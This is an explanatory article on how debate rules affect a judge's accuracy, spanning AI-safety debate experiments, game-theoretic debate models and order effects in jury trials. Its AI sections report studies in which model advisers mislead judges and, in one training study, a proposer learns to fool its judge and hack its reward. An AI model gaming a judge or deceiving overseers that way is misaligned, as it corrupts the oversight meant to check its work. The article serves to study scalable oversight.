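# How the rules of a debate affect whether its judge reaches the truth

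## What a debate before a judge is, and how its accuracy is measured

In a debate before a judge, two well-informed parties argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides between them. The judge may be one person, a jury or an AI model. In each case, the judge cannot reliably answer the question alone and has to work from what the two parties, who each have a stake in the outcome, choose to present.

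In a criminal trial, the prosecution and defence have worked with the evidence for months, while the jurors first see it in court, in the order and form the lawyers choose. In a debate tournament, two teams argue for and against a motion, usually on sides they did not choose, and a judge awards the round to one of them. In an AI debate, two models, often copies of the same one, defend different answers to a question, and the judge is a person or a weaker model.

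AI researchers took up debate because developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and those ratings stop being useful once raters can no longer tell a good answer from one that only looks good. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having models check each other. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human picks the winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument until an agent runs out of replies, rather than survey every reason for and against every destination.

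Debate relies on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as a question to test by experiment. They intended debate for training, where rewarding a model for winning changes how it behaves. Most experiments since then have used debate only at test time, with fixed models, to see whether the judge reaches the right verdict.

Lawyers in common-law countries have long defended the adversarial trial on similar grounds, arguing that a zealous advocate for each side will bring out that side's best evidence. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, draw this comparison and repeat the standard complaints about such trials: the more skilful advocate has an edge, prosecutors have more money than defenders, and lawyers hold evidence back to surprise the other side. An AI developer can remove some of these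 problems by having one model argue both sides, but that doesn't settle whether hearing two opposing accounts of the facts leads a judge to the truth.

### What a rule can change

A debate's protocol is its full set of rules, fixed before the debate starts. It sets who speaks first and last, how long speeches can be, how many rounds there are, and whether the debaters see each other's latest speech before replying. It also sets who may question whom, what the debaters may claim, which evidence the judge can check, who chooses the sides, and whether the verdict is simply a choice or a probability.

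Any of these rules may shift verdicts toward one side, seem fair or unfair to the participants, or change judge accuracy, which is the share of cases in which the judge picks the correct answer. People tend to infer one of these effects from another, but they are often wrong.

A rule can change how often each side wins a debate without changing how often the judge is right. Suppose 50 of 100 defendants are guilty. Under one speaking order, the jury convicts 40 of the guilty defendants and 10 of the innocent ones. Under another, it convicts 45 of the guilty and 15 of the innocent. The prosecution wins 60 cases instead of 50 under the second order, but the jury is right in 80 cases under both. Conversely, a rule that prevents five wrongful convictions and five wrongful acquittals makes the jury right in ten more cases without changing how many each side wins. Perceived fairness doesn't measure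 accuracy either, because a defendant may think well of a procedure that allows plenty of time to speak whether or not the extra time helps the jury.

### Where the right answer comes from

Measuring a judge's accuracy requires knowing the correct answer, which older kinds of debate do not supply. A tournament motion usually has no correct answer, and the judge votes for the team that argued better. A criminal charge does have one, but nobody typically knows it, as Spencer (2010) observed in *Estimating the Accuracy of Verdicts in Criminal Trials when Truth Is Unknown*.

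*Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer, 2007), by a statistician at Northwestern University, had already partly solved this problem. Spencer used criminal trials in which the presiding judge had written down a verdict before hearing the jury's, and did not assume that the judge was right. *Study*, a news item from the Innocence Project, an American group that works to free wrongly convicted prisoners, reports that judge and jury agreed in 77% of the 271 cases in the sample. When they disagree, one of them must be wrong. If judges are right at least as often as juries, then juries made at least half of those errors. Half of 23% is 11.5%, so juries can be right in at most about 88% of cases. Spencer's own upper limit was 87%, which means at least roughly one wrong verdict in eight.

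When judge and jury make the same mistake, the case looks like agreement, so the true figure could well be lower. Spencer also warned, in The Daily Northwestern's *Law study finds one in eight juries are mistaken* (2007), that the numbers hold only for the cases in the sample. The method gives an average for a batch of trials, so testing a rule would require comparable batches with and without that rule, which courts rarely provide.

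Mock trials come closer to measuring a rule's effect on accuracy, because the experimenter writes the case and can change one rule while keeping everything else the same. Conviction rates alone show only whether verdicts shifted, so someone must still establish which verdict is correct. *Estimating Juror Accuracy, Juror Ability, and the Relationship Between Them* (2011) uses a statistical model borrowed from educational testing to estimate which verdicts are correct. In a test with five written cases and 1,318 adults eligible for jury service, the verdicts the model identified as correct consistently matched the judge's instructions on the law. Even so, *The curious case of the jury-shaped hole* questions how closely mock juries resemble real ones, and complains that research on jury deliberation is almost entirely indirect.

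AI researchers can measure accuracy more easily because they can choose the questions. They use quiz questions with known answers, mathematics problems with a reference solution, or programming tasks where running the code shows whether it works. The experimenter has the correct answers but does not show them to the judge.

### Debate against a single adviser

Much of the AI research builds on a design that Michael and colleagues used at New York University. The debaters read a science-fiction story, on average about 27,700 characters long, which the judge never sees. The judge gets a question about the story and two answers, one correct and one wrong but tempting, and each debater defends a randomly assigned answer. Both write opening statements without seeing the other's, then take turns. Each turn is limited to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software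 verifies. After each round, the judge gives a probability for each answer, then either stops or accepts a small penalty to hear more. The experimenters compare the final verdict with the answer key. Because the stories are fiction, general knowledge is almost no help, and nearly all judges began close to fifty-fifty.

To find out what an opponent adds, the team also ran consultancies, in which the judge questions a single adviser. The adviser has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer and gets twice the space per turn. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares this to the ordinary situation of a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

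With human debaters, many of them from the university's debate team, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was statistically significant, but not by much (p = 0.04), and the comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy only in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. When GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, argued instead, debate no longer had an advantage, and judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies.

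The most likely reason is that GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, which left an opponent little to correct. Human consultants who had to defend the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it defended the correct one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the hidden stories and made the AI debaters more persuasive. The strongest debater, GPT-4-Turbo, drafted sixteen versions of each argument, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, against 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers. AI judges were right 76%, 54% and 48% of the time. As the arguers became more persuasive,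 accuracy rose in debate and fell in consultancy, a pattern that is still of interest even though the models are long out of date.

In both experiments the judges started with no opinion. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 judges who already had one, half with mainstream and half with sceptical views about COVID-19. The judges ruled on factual claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, after consultancy.

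The ten-point gap came mainly from the mainstream judges, for whom debate beat consultancy by 15.2 points. For the sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which chance could explain. Debate itself helped both groups about equally, raising their accuracy by about seven points. But consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56%, while it did the sceptics no harm. A comparison with consultancy therefore partly measures how much damage a bad adviser does.

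### Counting the mistakes

Accuracy also counts two kinds of error together. In many newer AI debates, one model, the proposer, gives an answer, another, the critic, checks or attacks it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. The judge can therefore err by accepting a wrong answer or by rejecting a correct one. In a hypothetical example, a judge rules on 100 answers, 80 of them correct.

| | Answer is correct (80) | Answer is wrong (20) |
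|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 68 right verdicts | 8 false acceptances |
| Judge rejects | 12 false rejections | 12 right verdicts |

Suppose a judge rules on 100 answers, 80 correct and 20 wrong, and accepts 68 of the correct ones and 8 of the wrong ones. The judge is right about 68 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so its accuracy is 80%. Its false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts, is 8 out of 20, or 40%. Its false rejection rate, the share of correct answers it rejects, is 12 out of 80, or 15%. A judge who accepted every answer without reading anything would also be 80% accurate, but its false acceptance rate would be 100%.

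Macro-F1 distinguishes the two judges. It is the average of two scores, one for correct answers and one for wrong answers. Each score is twice the number of right verdicts on that class of answer, divided by that doubled number plus the total number of wrong verdicts. The judge in the table scores 136/156, or 0.87, on correct answers and 24/44, or 0.55, on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.71. The judge who accepts everything scores 0.89 and 0, for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

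*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses this measure because consultancy makes judges inclined to agree with the proposer, and plain accuracy can favor a judge that defaults to one verdict. The paper tested five pairings of debater and judge on programming and logic tasks. In the three pairings where the critic helped, the false acceptance rate fell by 7.3 to 10 percentage points and the false rejection rate hardly changed. If verdicts serve as rewards in training, reducing false acceptances matters more, because they train a model to produce flawed work, while false rejections only withhold a reward from good work.

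The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four cells of the table into one number, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no better than guessing) to 1 (always right). It is the product of the two counts of right verdicts minus the product of the two counts of errors, divided by the square root of the product of the four row and column totals. For the table, that is (68 × 12 − 8 × 12) / √(76 × 24 × 80 × 20), or about 0.42. For the judge who accepts everything, the formula gives zero divided by zero, which statisticians treat as 0 by convention.

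*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) used the coefficient to track a judge during training on mathematics problems. The proposer's share of correct answers changes during training, which can change the judge's accuracy even if the judge is no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while the coefficient fell, a sign that the proposer was learning to fool the judge. The coefficient stayed level for much longer when there was a critic.

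A judge who gives probabilities can also be well or badly calibrated. When a calibrated judge gives verdicts with 70% confidence, 70% of them are right. Michael and colleagues sorted final verdicts into bands of confidence and averaged the distance between confidence and accuracy, which came to 0.11 in human debates and 0.17 in human consultancies. Other researchers prefer the Brier score, which *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines as the average squared distance between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. In the COVID-19 experiment of Rahman and colleagues, the score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so judges with a single adviser did worse than if they had always said 50%. The score also improves when a judge gets more cases right, so it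 doesn't measure calibration alone.

### Why hidden evidence makes debate look better

In the standard design, the debaters can read a story that is hidden from the judge. Without the story, the judge can do little better than guess, so almost any genuine quotation from it helps. Some of the improvement in accuracy therefore comes from quotations giving the judge missing evidence, and would appear even if the debaters never tested each other's arguments.

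In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on nine tasks. Some tasks involved a text hidden from the judge, while in others, such as mathematics and logic, the judge and debaters saw the same material. Debate beat consultancy on every task. It was clearly better than having the judge answer alone only on tasks with a hidden text. On the others, its advantage was small or absent. Khan and colleagues had found the same thing in earlier trials where the judge and debaters were the same model with the same information. They attributed this to the judge's ability to rely on its own knowledge and ignore the debate.

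Consultancy is also an easy baseline for debate to beat. As Kenton, Siegel and colleagues acknowledged, a consultant who must defend the wrong answer half the time is worse than most real advisers. Elasky and colleagues avoided this problem by letting the proposer defend its own answer in both conditions, so that the critic was the only difference. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* includes a judge with no advisers and a "double consultancy", in which the judge reads two advisers' independent answers. If judges are more accurate with debate than with double consultancy, they have gained something from the exchange itself, beyond hearing from two sources.

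Debate can still help human judges when the debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. Debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. The debate group started about ten points lower, so it had more room to improve, but it also finished about nine points higher.

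The results for AI judges were not as consistent. Among those tested without an implanted belief, GPT-5.2 improved in accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

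## Formal models of who may argue what, and when

Economists have studied debate with formal models instead of actual debates. They reduce a debate to a few facts and a few permitted moves, then calculate how often a judge would be right under each set of rules. These calculations are exact, but their results depend on the model's assumptions.

### Five reports and time for two

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) looked for the rules that give a judge the best chance of reaching the right conclusion when time is short. In one example, debater A tries to convince a judge that television channel A is better than channel B, and debater B argues the opposite. An expert has written a report for each of the five weekdays, naming the better channel on that day. Both debaters know all five reports, while the judge has seen none and wants to choose the channel that was better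 on most days.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's model, a judge must decide which of two channels, A or B, won more days of a five-day week. The string AABBB can stand for a week in which A won on Monday and Tuesday and B won on the other three days. There are 32 such strings, or states, all equally likely. A debater can produce a report that favours their own side, but cannot misquote one or produce one that favours the opponent. With unlimited time, the judge could ask A for three favourable reports and always choose correctly. Glazer and Rubinstein therefore allowed only two reports per debate and counted the states in which the judge picks the wrong channel.

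With no debaters, a judge who read two reports at random and guessed when they disagreed would be wrong in 10 of the 32 states on average. To do better, the judge has to learn something from the debaters' choice of reports.

Suppose only A speaks and presents two reports. If the judge accepts any two favourable reports, A wins every state with two or more favourable days, and the judge is again wrong in 10 states. The judge does much better by requiring two favourable reports from Monday to Wednesday, or favourable reports from both Thursday and Friday. If A has three favourable days, at least two must fall in the same group, so A never loses unfairly. A wins unfairly in four states: AABBB, ABABB, BAABB and BBBAA. No rule for a single speaker leads to fewer mistakes.

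Letting both debaters speak at once, with one report each, is slightly worse, with a minimum of five mistakes. One rule that achieves this minimum treats the week as a circle, with Monday following Friday, and lets B win only by naming a day next to A's. In AABBB, B ought to win. But B needs Friday if A names Monday, and Wednesday if A names Tuesday, so B has to guess and is wrong half the time. Ten states work like this, so the rule makes five mistakes on average.

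If B speaks after A, B no longer has to guess, and the minimum falls to three. Blanchenay (2010) says in *Sequential versus simultaneous debates* that taking turns makes it easier for the debater who is right to corner the other. The best rule specifies which replies defeat which openings.

| A opens with | B wins only by replying with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
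| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

In the state ABBAA, A has Monday, Thursday and Friday and should win. If A opens with Monday or Thursday, B replies with Tuesday and wins. But if A opens with Friday, B needs Monday or Thursday to reply and has neither. A knows all five reports, so A opens with Friday and the judge gets the right answer.

The rule fails in three states. In AABBB, A opens with Monday and B cannot produce Tuesday, so A wins with only two days. The same happens in BBAAB when A opens with Wednesday. In ABABA, A has three days but B can answer each of them, so A loses.

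No reply table can make fewer than three mistakes. A wins exactly when A holds an opening day and all the days that would answer it, so the table above contains five winning sets, such as Monday–Tuesday and Tuesday–Wednesday–Friday. A should win in all ten cases where A holds exactly three days, and each case that no winning set covers is a mistake. A three-day set covers one case and adds no mistakes. A two-day set covers three cases but adds one mistake, because A also wins with only those two days. Five three-day sets leave at least five cases uncovered. Replacing one with a two-day set leaves at least three uncovered and adds one mistake, for a total of at least four. With two two-day sets, at least one case is uncovered and two mistakes are added, for a total of at least three. Three two-day sets add three mistakes by themselves, and a one-day set would add five.

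### Why the same reply can be strong or weak

In this table, neither the Monday report nor the Wednesday report counts as an answer to the other, while the Thursday and Friday reports each count as an answer to the other. If every report had a fixed strength, one report in each pair would beat the other whichever came first. Yet all five reports carry equal weight, and the result on one day gives no information about another.

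Glazer and Rubinstein proved that every optimal rule in their model has this feature. An optimal table contains at most eight winning replies, but five days form ten pairs, so in at least two pairs neither report answers the other.

People seem to judge replies in a similar way. The two economists asked 58 students at Tel Aviv University how to answer a report about Tuesday when Wednesday's and Thursday's reports were both favourable. About 69% chose Wednesday. In another question, an opponent showed that education had got worse in Bangkok, and students could reply with evidence that it had improved in one other capital. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. These small surveys measured only what students found persuasive, so they provide no evidence about accuracy.

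A distant reply suggests that the debater had no closer one. If A opens with Monday and B replies with Wednesday, the judge can infer that Tuesday favours A, because B would have won by replying with Tuesday. Two known days then favour A and one favours B, so B needs both remaining days for a majority, and A is right with probability 3/4. If B replies with Thursday or Friday instead, the judge can infer that Tuesday and Wednesday both favour A, which gives A a majority. This assumes that a debater without a winning reply produces the earliest favourable report.

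If B replies with Tuesday, the judge can also infer that A's other possible winning sets are incomplete, because A would have opened with a different day if that could have won. Five states fit this exchange, and A has the majority in only one of them, ABABA, so siding with B is correct with probability 4/5. Similar reasoning for the other exchanges shows that the judge has no reason to abandon the table after hearing the arguments, even though the table looks arbitrary.

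*Effective persuasion* (2011) also finds that the best reply depends on the opening. In its model, speakers want to move an audience's opinion and dislike losing ground more than they like gaining it. The opening speaker should then start with weaker arguments, and the other should answer weak arguments with weak ones and strong arguments with strong ones. These strategies are meant to win the debate and don't necessarily make the audience more accurate.

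### The same procedure under different readings

The three-mistake result requires the judge to apply the table and the debaters to know it. In a more natural reading, the judge expects A to open with the earliest favourable day and B to reply with the next day after that which favours B. The judge counts any day a debater skips as a point for the opponent, and sides with A if the count is tied. The debaters have no reason to depart from this pattern, yet the judge is now wrong in seven states. In AABBB, A opens with Monday and B replies with Wednesday. The judge correctly infers that Tuesday is A's, counts two days to one, and picks A without hearing about Thursday and Friday, which also favour B.

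Glazer and Rubinstein think real rules of argument have to be simple enough to state in ordinary language. With the five capitals, people might require B to answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East. This rule also leads to seven mistakes, the fewest possible for a sequential rule that uses only those two categories. Requiring a single speaker to show two cities from the same category leads to only four. So the advantage of hearing both sides, which was only one state in 32 to begin with, can disappear when the rule has to be easy to describe.

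Glazer and Rubinstein tried other vocabularies in a later note on the same model, *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate*. If the five facts lie in a row and B must answer with a neighbour of A's fact, as the students' choices would suggest, the judge makes five mistakes. The table below adds the number of states in which A wins under each rule; A should win in 16.

| Who speaks | When A wins | Mistakes in 32 states | Judge accuracy | States A wins |
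|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | A shows any two facts | 10 | 69% | 26 |
| A only | A shows two facts from the same group | 4 | 88% | 20 |
| A and B at once | B's fact is not next to A's on the circle | 5 | 84% | 16 |
| A, then B | B lacks a reply from the best table | 3 | 91% | 17 |
| A, then B | B cannot answer with a neighbouring fact | 5 | 84% | 15 |
| A, then B | B cannot answer from the same group | 7 | 78% | 11 |
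| A, then B | A is level or ahead once skipped facts count | 7 | 78% | 21 |

The last two rules have the same speaking order and the same accuracy, but A wins nearly twice as often under one as under the other because the judge interprets the reply differently. Someone who looked only at win rates might wrongly conclude that speaking first is a handicap under one rule and an advantage under the other.

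Taking turns can also favour a position for reasons unrelated to truth. Blanchenay describes an unfinished model by Levy and Razin in which debaters compete for two slots of a judge's attention. One position can be explained in one slot, and the other needs both. The simple position always wins when the debaters bid for the slots in turn, but wins three times in four when they bid at the same time. If there are more slots and the judge is likely enough to prefer the complicated position after understanding both, the complicated position does better, especially when the debaters bid in turn. The model doesn't designate either position as correct, so it shows only which side the procedure favours.

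### Two ways to remove every mistake

The judge can avoid all mistakes if A claims more than A has to prove. A names three days as favourable, and B wins only by producing a report that shows one of them is not. If A really has three favourable days, B cannot refute the list. If A has fewer, every list of three contains a false entry, and B knows which one it is. The judge never has to read more than one report. Proponents of AI debate hope for something similar, that an opponent can defeat a false case by exposing a single flaw.

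Allowing concessions also works, even if A cannot make unsupported claims. The week is again a circle, with Monday following Friday. If A claims a day, B must show that one of the next two days is B's. If A concedes a day, B must show that the day before it, or one of the two days after it, is B's. In ABABA, where the reply table gives the wrong result, A can concede Thursday. B then has no valid reply, because Wednesday, Friday and Monday are all A's.

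The improvement comes from giving A more possible openings. There are ten ways to hold exactly three days, but A has five openings if A can only produce a favourable report. Concessions add five more, so each combination has an opening that tests it. Naming three days identifies the combination directly.

All these results depend on evidence that nobody can fake. Glazer and Rubinstein justify this by assuming either that debaters won't lie or that making an argument means producing hard proof. Otherwise, B could always invent the reply the table requires, so B would win in all 32 states and the judge would be right in 16, no better than a coin toss. The three-day list is more robust because A's claims need no proof, but it also fails if B can fake a refutation. The quotation checks in the New York University experiments give judges a limited version of the proof these models require.

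*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) studies what happens when parties can lie to a judge but face a penalty for it. Without a penalty, the judge learns nothing in situations where every party wants the wrong decision, and a party is believable only when it recommends the option it likes less. If the penalty grows with a lie's distance from the truth, two opposed parties who speak publicly and in turn can lead the judge to the right decision.

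In this model, both parties know a number that is positive if option A is better and negative if option B is. The party who wants option A speaks first. If that party reports a negative number, the judge believes it. If it reports a positive number, the judge accepts it unless the opponent reports a number so far below zero that it would not be worth faking even to win. So the opponent cannot gain by lying when the number is positive, but can defeat a false claim that it is positive. Knowing this, the first speaker tells the truth, and the opponent has nothing to correct.

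Two opposed parties who report at the same time cannot sustain this honesty, because small lies near zero carry little penalty and neither party can respond to the other's. Parties who want the same outcome cannot sustain it either, because they can agree on a lie beforehand. Vaccari's result requires both parties to know the truth exactly. To set the burden of proof, the judge must also know roughly how much the parties value winning and how large their penalties for lying are. The result shows only that an honest outcome is possible, since the judge could respond to disagreement in other ways.

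### When opposed parties reveal everything

Without a limit on the number of reports, the television example is easy even for a naive judge. A produces every report that favours A, B produces the rest, and the judge counts them. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when such competition brings out all the relevant facts, assuming the parties can withhold information but not falsify it. As Gentzkow and Kamenica restate the paper's condition, this happens if, whatever the truth is, at least one party wants the judge to know it.

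Opposed interests matter most when the judge is unsophisticated or poorly informed. A sophisticated judge who knows which facts could exist and what each party wants may not need competition between the parties. This judge can ask A for three reports and treat a failure to produce them as proof that A lacks them. A judge who takes statements at face value, or doesn't know what to ask for, cannot draw that inference. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition alone does not generally make up for these limitations, but that it can when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

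Their result also depends on evidence being cheap to present. According to *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, if disclosing verifiable facts is costly, each party may disclose less because it expects others to disclose more. Adding a party can then leave the judge worse off. If hiding or falsifying facts costs money instead, more disclosure by one party can encourage more by the others.

A legal system could instead have the judge look for the evidence. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), by the economist Hyun Song Shin, compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who relies on two opposed parties. Shin found that the adversarial procedure is strictly better even if the arbitrator is, on average, as well informed as the parties, because the arbitrator can decide who bears the burden of proof. If a party that probably has access to favourable evidence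 produces none, the arbitrator can count its silence against it, whereas an arbitrator who investigates alone and finds nothing may have been unlucky.

That advantage exists only if the judge has some idea of what each party is likely to know and the parties cannot manufacture evidence. It also depends on how evidence reaches the judge. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) assumed that evidence is costly to produce. In their adversarial procedure, the judge sees the most favourable piece of evidence from each side and decides from the difference between them. In their inquisitorial procedure, a neutral investigator averages a sample. Neither procedure is better in every case, because the parties know more but the investigator has no reason to select extreme results.

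### Who should speak first on a committee

Advocates want to win, but a committee member may care more about looking competent. *Information aggregation in debate* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2001) models experts who each receive a private hint about the right decision and speak once, in turn. Everyone knows how reliable each expert's hints tend to be. The truth later becomes public, and the experts' reputations rise or fall accordingly.

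An expert in this position may suppress a hint that contradicts the prevailing view, because the hint is probably wrong. If an expert's hints are right with probability *r*, the expert reports them honestly only while the group gives each answer a probability between 1 − *r* and *r*. Outside that range, the expert backs the more likely answer regardless of the hint, and listeners learn nothing from it.

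A traditional remedy is to let junior members speak first, before their seniors can intimidate them. The Talmud prescribes this order for judges in capital cases. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that it can fail, using an example with four experts whose hints are right about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. Suppose the committee must decide whether a defendant is guilty, and starts at even odds. The three weaker experts have hints of guilt, and the strongest has a hint of innocence. Together, the four hints put the odds of guilt at 5 to 3.

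If the experts speak from weakest to strongest, the two weakest move the odds to 3 to 1 for guilt. The next expert would say "guilty" even with a hint of innocence, so that statement carries no information. The strongest expert then says "innocent", the odds become 5 to 3 for innocence, and the committee acquits. If the last two experts swap places, the strongest lowers the odds of guilt before the other speaks. The other expert can then honestly report a hint of guilt, and the committee convicts, which is the verdict that the four hints together support.

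No single speaking order works for every committee. With five or more experts of nearly equal ability, every order may lose information the committee needs. A more able member can lead to worse decisions because others defer to that member. If the committee starts at even odds, simultaneous reports avoid this problem, since nobody has heard anyone to defer to. If it already leans one way, taking turns can be better. Suppose it thinks there is a 65% chance the defendant is guilty, and one expert is right 70% of the time and another 60%. If the weaker expert spoke first, they would not contradict the committee. But if the stronger expert speaks first and says "innocent", the probability of guilt falls to about 44%, and the weaker one can report honestly.

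These findings apply to experts who care only about their reputations, receive independent and imperfect hints, and know no better than the judge how reliable those hints are. Ottaviani and Sørensen argue that some bias can help. When opinion has moved far toward conviction, a member who would prefer acquittal has a reason to speak up that offsets the pressure to conform, so the discussion can stay informative. A member with too strong a bias argues for acquittal whatever the evidence, so the others learn nothing from the argument.

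## The first and last word in trials and debate tournaments

In the formal models, the second speaker gains an advantage by choosing a reply that fits the opening. D'Agostino and Seidmann (2022) reached a similar result for courts in *The order of presentation in trials*. They found that litigants who share the same witnesses, none of whom can lie, may prefer to go second but never to go first. Human judges may also respond to order itself, giving extra weight to what they heard first (a primacy effect) or last (a recency effect), even when both orders contain the same evidence.

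### Who gets the last word in court

A common-law criminal trial usually starts with opening statements, the prosecution's first. The prosecution then calls its witnesses, the defence calls its own, and the lawyers make closing arguments. In US federal courts the prosecution closes first, the defence responds, and the prosecution gets a rebuttal, so the prosecution has both the first and the last word.

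The usual reason given for letting one side address the jury last is that it has the burden of proof. Supporters of the rule think this especially fair in criminal trials, where the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Mitchell (2000), in *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?*, also reports an argument about appeals. A defendant convicted after an improper prosecution rebuttal can appeal, but the prosecution would have no remedy if a defence lawyer made an improper final speech and won an acquittal.

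Mitchell, a law professor at Seattle University, rejects the burden-of-proof argument. American criminal procedure deliberately gives its formal advantages to the defendant, even if this makes the truth somewhat harder to reach, because its main purpose is to protect innocent people. Compensating the prosecution for its heavy burden works against that purpose.

A few states have departed from the usual order. When Mitchell wrote, Florida gave the last word to defendants who offered no evidence beyond their own testimony. California gave it to the defence in the penalty phase, because neither side bears the burden of proof at that stage. Minnesota once let the defence speak last in every criminal trial, but later gave the prosecution a rebuttal.

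German law guarantees the defendant the last word. If the prosecution answers the defence's closing argument, the defence may speak again (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017, *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*). According to *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* (Qiao and Lagnado, 2025), England and Wales also allow the defendant to make final representations before the verdict.

### Experiments with mock jurors

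In 1968 the legal scholar Lawson reviewed the research and predicted, with some confidence, that jurors are subject to primacy effects. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) varied which side's evidence mock jurors saw first and whether the arguments ran from weak to strong or strong to weak. According to Engel and colleagues, three of the four conditions instead produced a significant recency effect.

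*Witnesses and Their Testimony* (Pennington, 1982) argued that experiments like this one were too unlike a trial. Pennington kept the structure of a criminal trial and varied the order of the witnesses and their testimony. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses, and the most incriminating parts of their testimony, came first. This primacy effect is more relevant to where a party should put its best witness than to which party should speak last.

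Costabile and Klein (2005) had either the first or the last witness give a critical piece of incriminating evidence. Mock jurors convicted more often when the last witness gave it. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, add that the effect held whether or not the evidence was admissible, and that memory may explain it, since the jurors recalled late evidence more easily when deciding.

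The last item also has to be strong to have much effect. Schweitzer and Nuñez (2021), in *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts*, gave participants a homicide trial with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence in different orders. More participants convicted when the last piece was strong than when it was weak. A further study, using another case and six pieces of evidence, found a recency effect again but no primacy effect. An earlier experiment by McKenzie and colleagues (2002) is consistent with this. Participants put the probability of guilt at 0.72 when a weak defence followed a strong prosecution and at 0.75 in the reverse order, so speaking last helped the weak defence by only three percentage points.

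Engel and colleagues ran two online experiments, with 221 and 332 participants, about an employee accused of stealing from the company safe. Few people knew the access code, and a confident eyewitness placed the employee at the scene. But someone saw the employee soon afterwards in a place that was hard to reach so quickly. Participants could see each piece of evidence only once.

In the first experiment, 32% of participants convicted when the evidence for innocence came last, and 40% when the two kinds of evidence alternated, according to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, which discusses the version published in 2020. Chance could explain the difference in convictions (p = 0.21), but participants' estimates of the probability of guilt differed significantly. The second experiment also tested the reverse order, with the evidence for guilt last, and found a clearer effect.

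After seeing half the evidence, about half the participants also had to say which way they leaned. The table gives this group's results in the second experiment.

| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Final estimate of probability of guilt | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt first, innocence last | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| Alternating | 27% | 60% | 45% |
| Innocence first, guilt last | 12% | 64% | 58% |

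The halfway opinions followed the evidence seen so far. By the end the ranking had reversed, and the participants who had been most suspicious of the employee were the least likely to convict. Engel and colleagues found no primacy effect, although they had thought that an early opinion might become fixed and affect how participants judged later evidence. Participants did adjust their view of the evidence to fit their verdict, rating supporting items as stronger and conflicting items as weaker than they had before reading the case, but they did so to a similar degree in every order.

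From these results, Engel and colleagues conclude that the defendant should speak last if the law wants to prevent false convictions. Their experiments don't show that this would make verdicts more accurate. In the version of the case they used, the evidence made guilt more than 99.9% likely, so convicting was almost certainly correct. By that measure, 58% of participants were right when the evidence for guilt came last, and 33% were right when the evidence for innocence came last. Their recommendation rests on the principle that a false conviction is worse than a false acquittal. Testing whether speaking last protects innocent defendants would require a second case in which the defendant is probably innocent.

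Legal training does not remove the effect. Wojciechowski and colleagues gave summaries of six real Polish criminal cases to judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people, who rated guilt from 1 to 10. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sample was 120 people and 715 final ratings. Ratings were higher when the incriminating part came last (F = 54.4, p < 0.001), and no professional group was less susceptible than the others. Two OpenAI models given the same cases also showed a recency effect.

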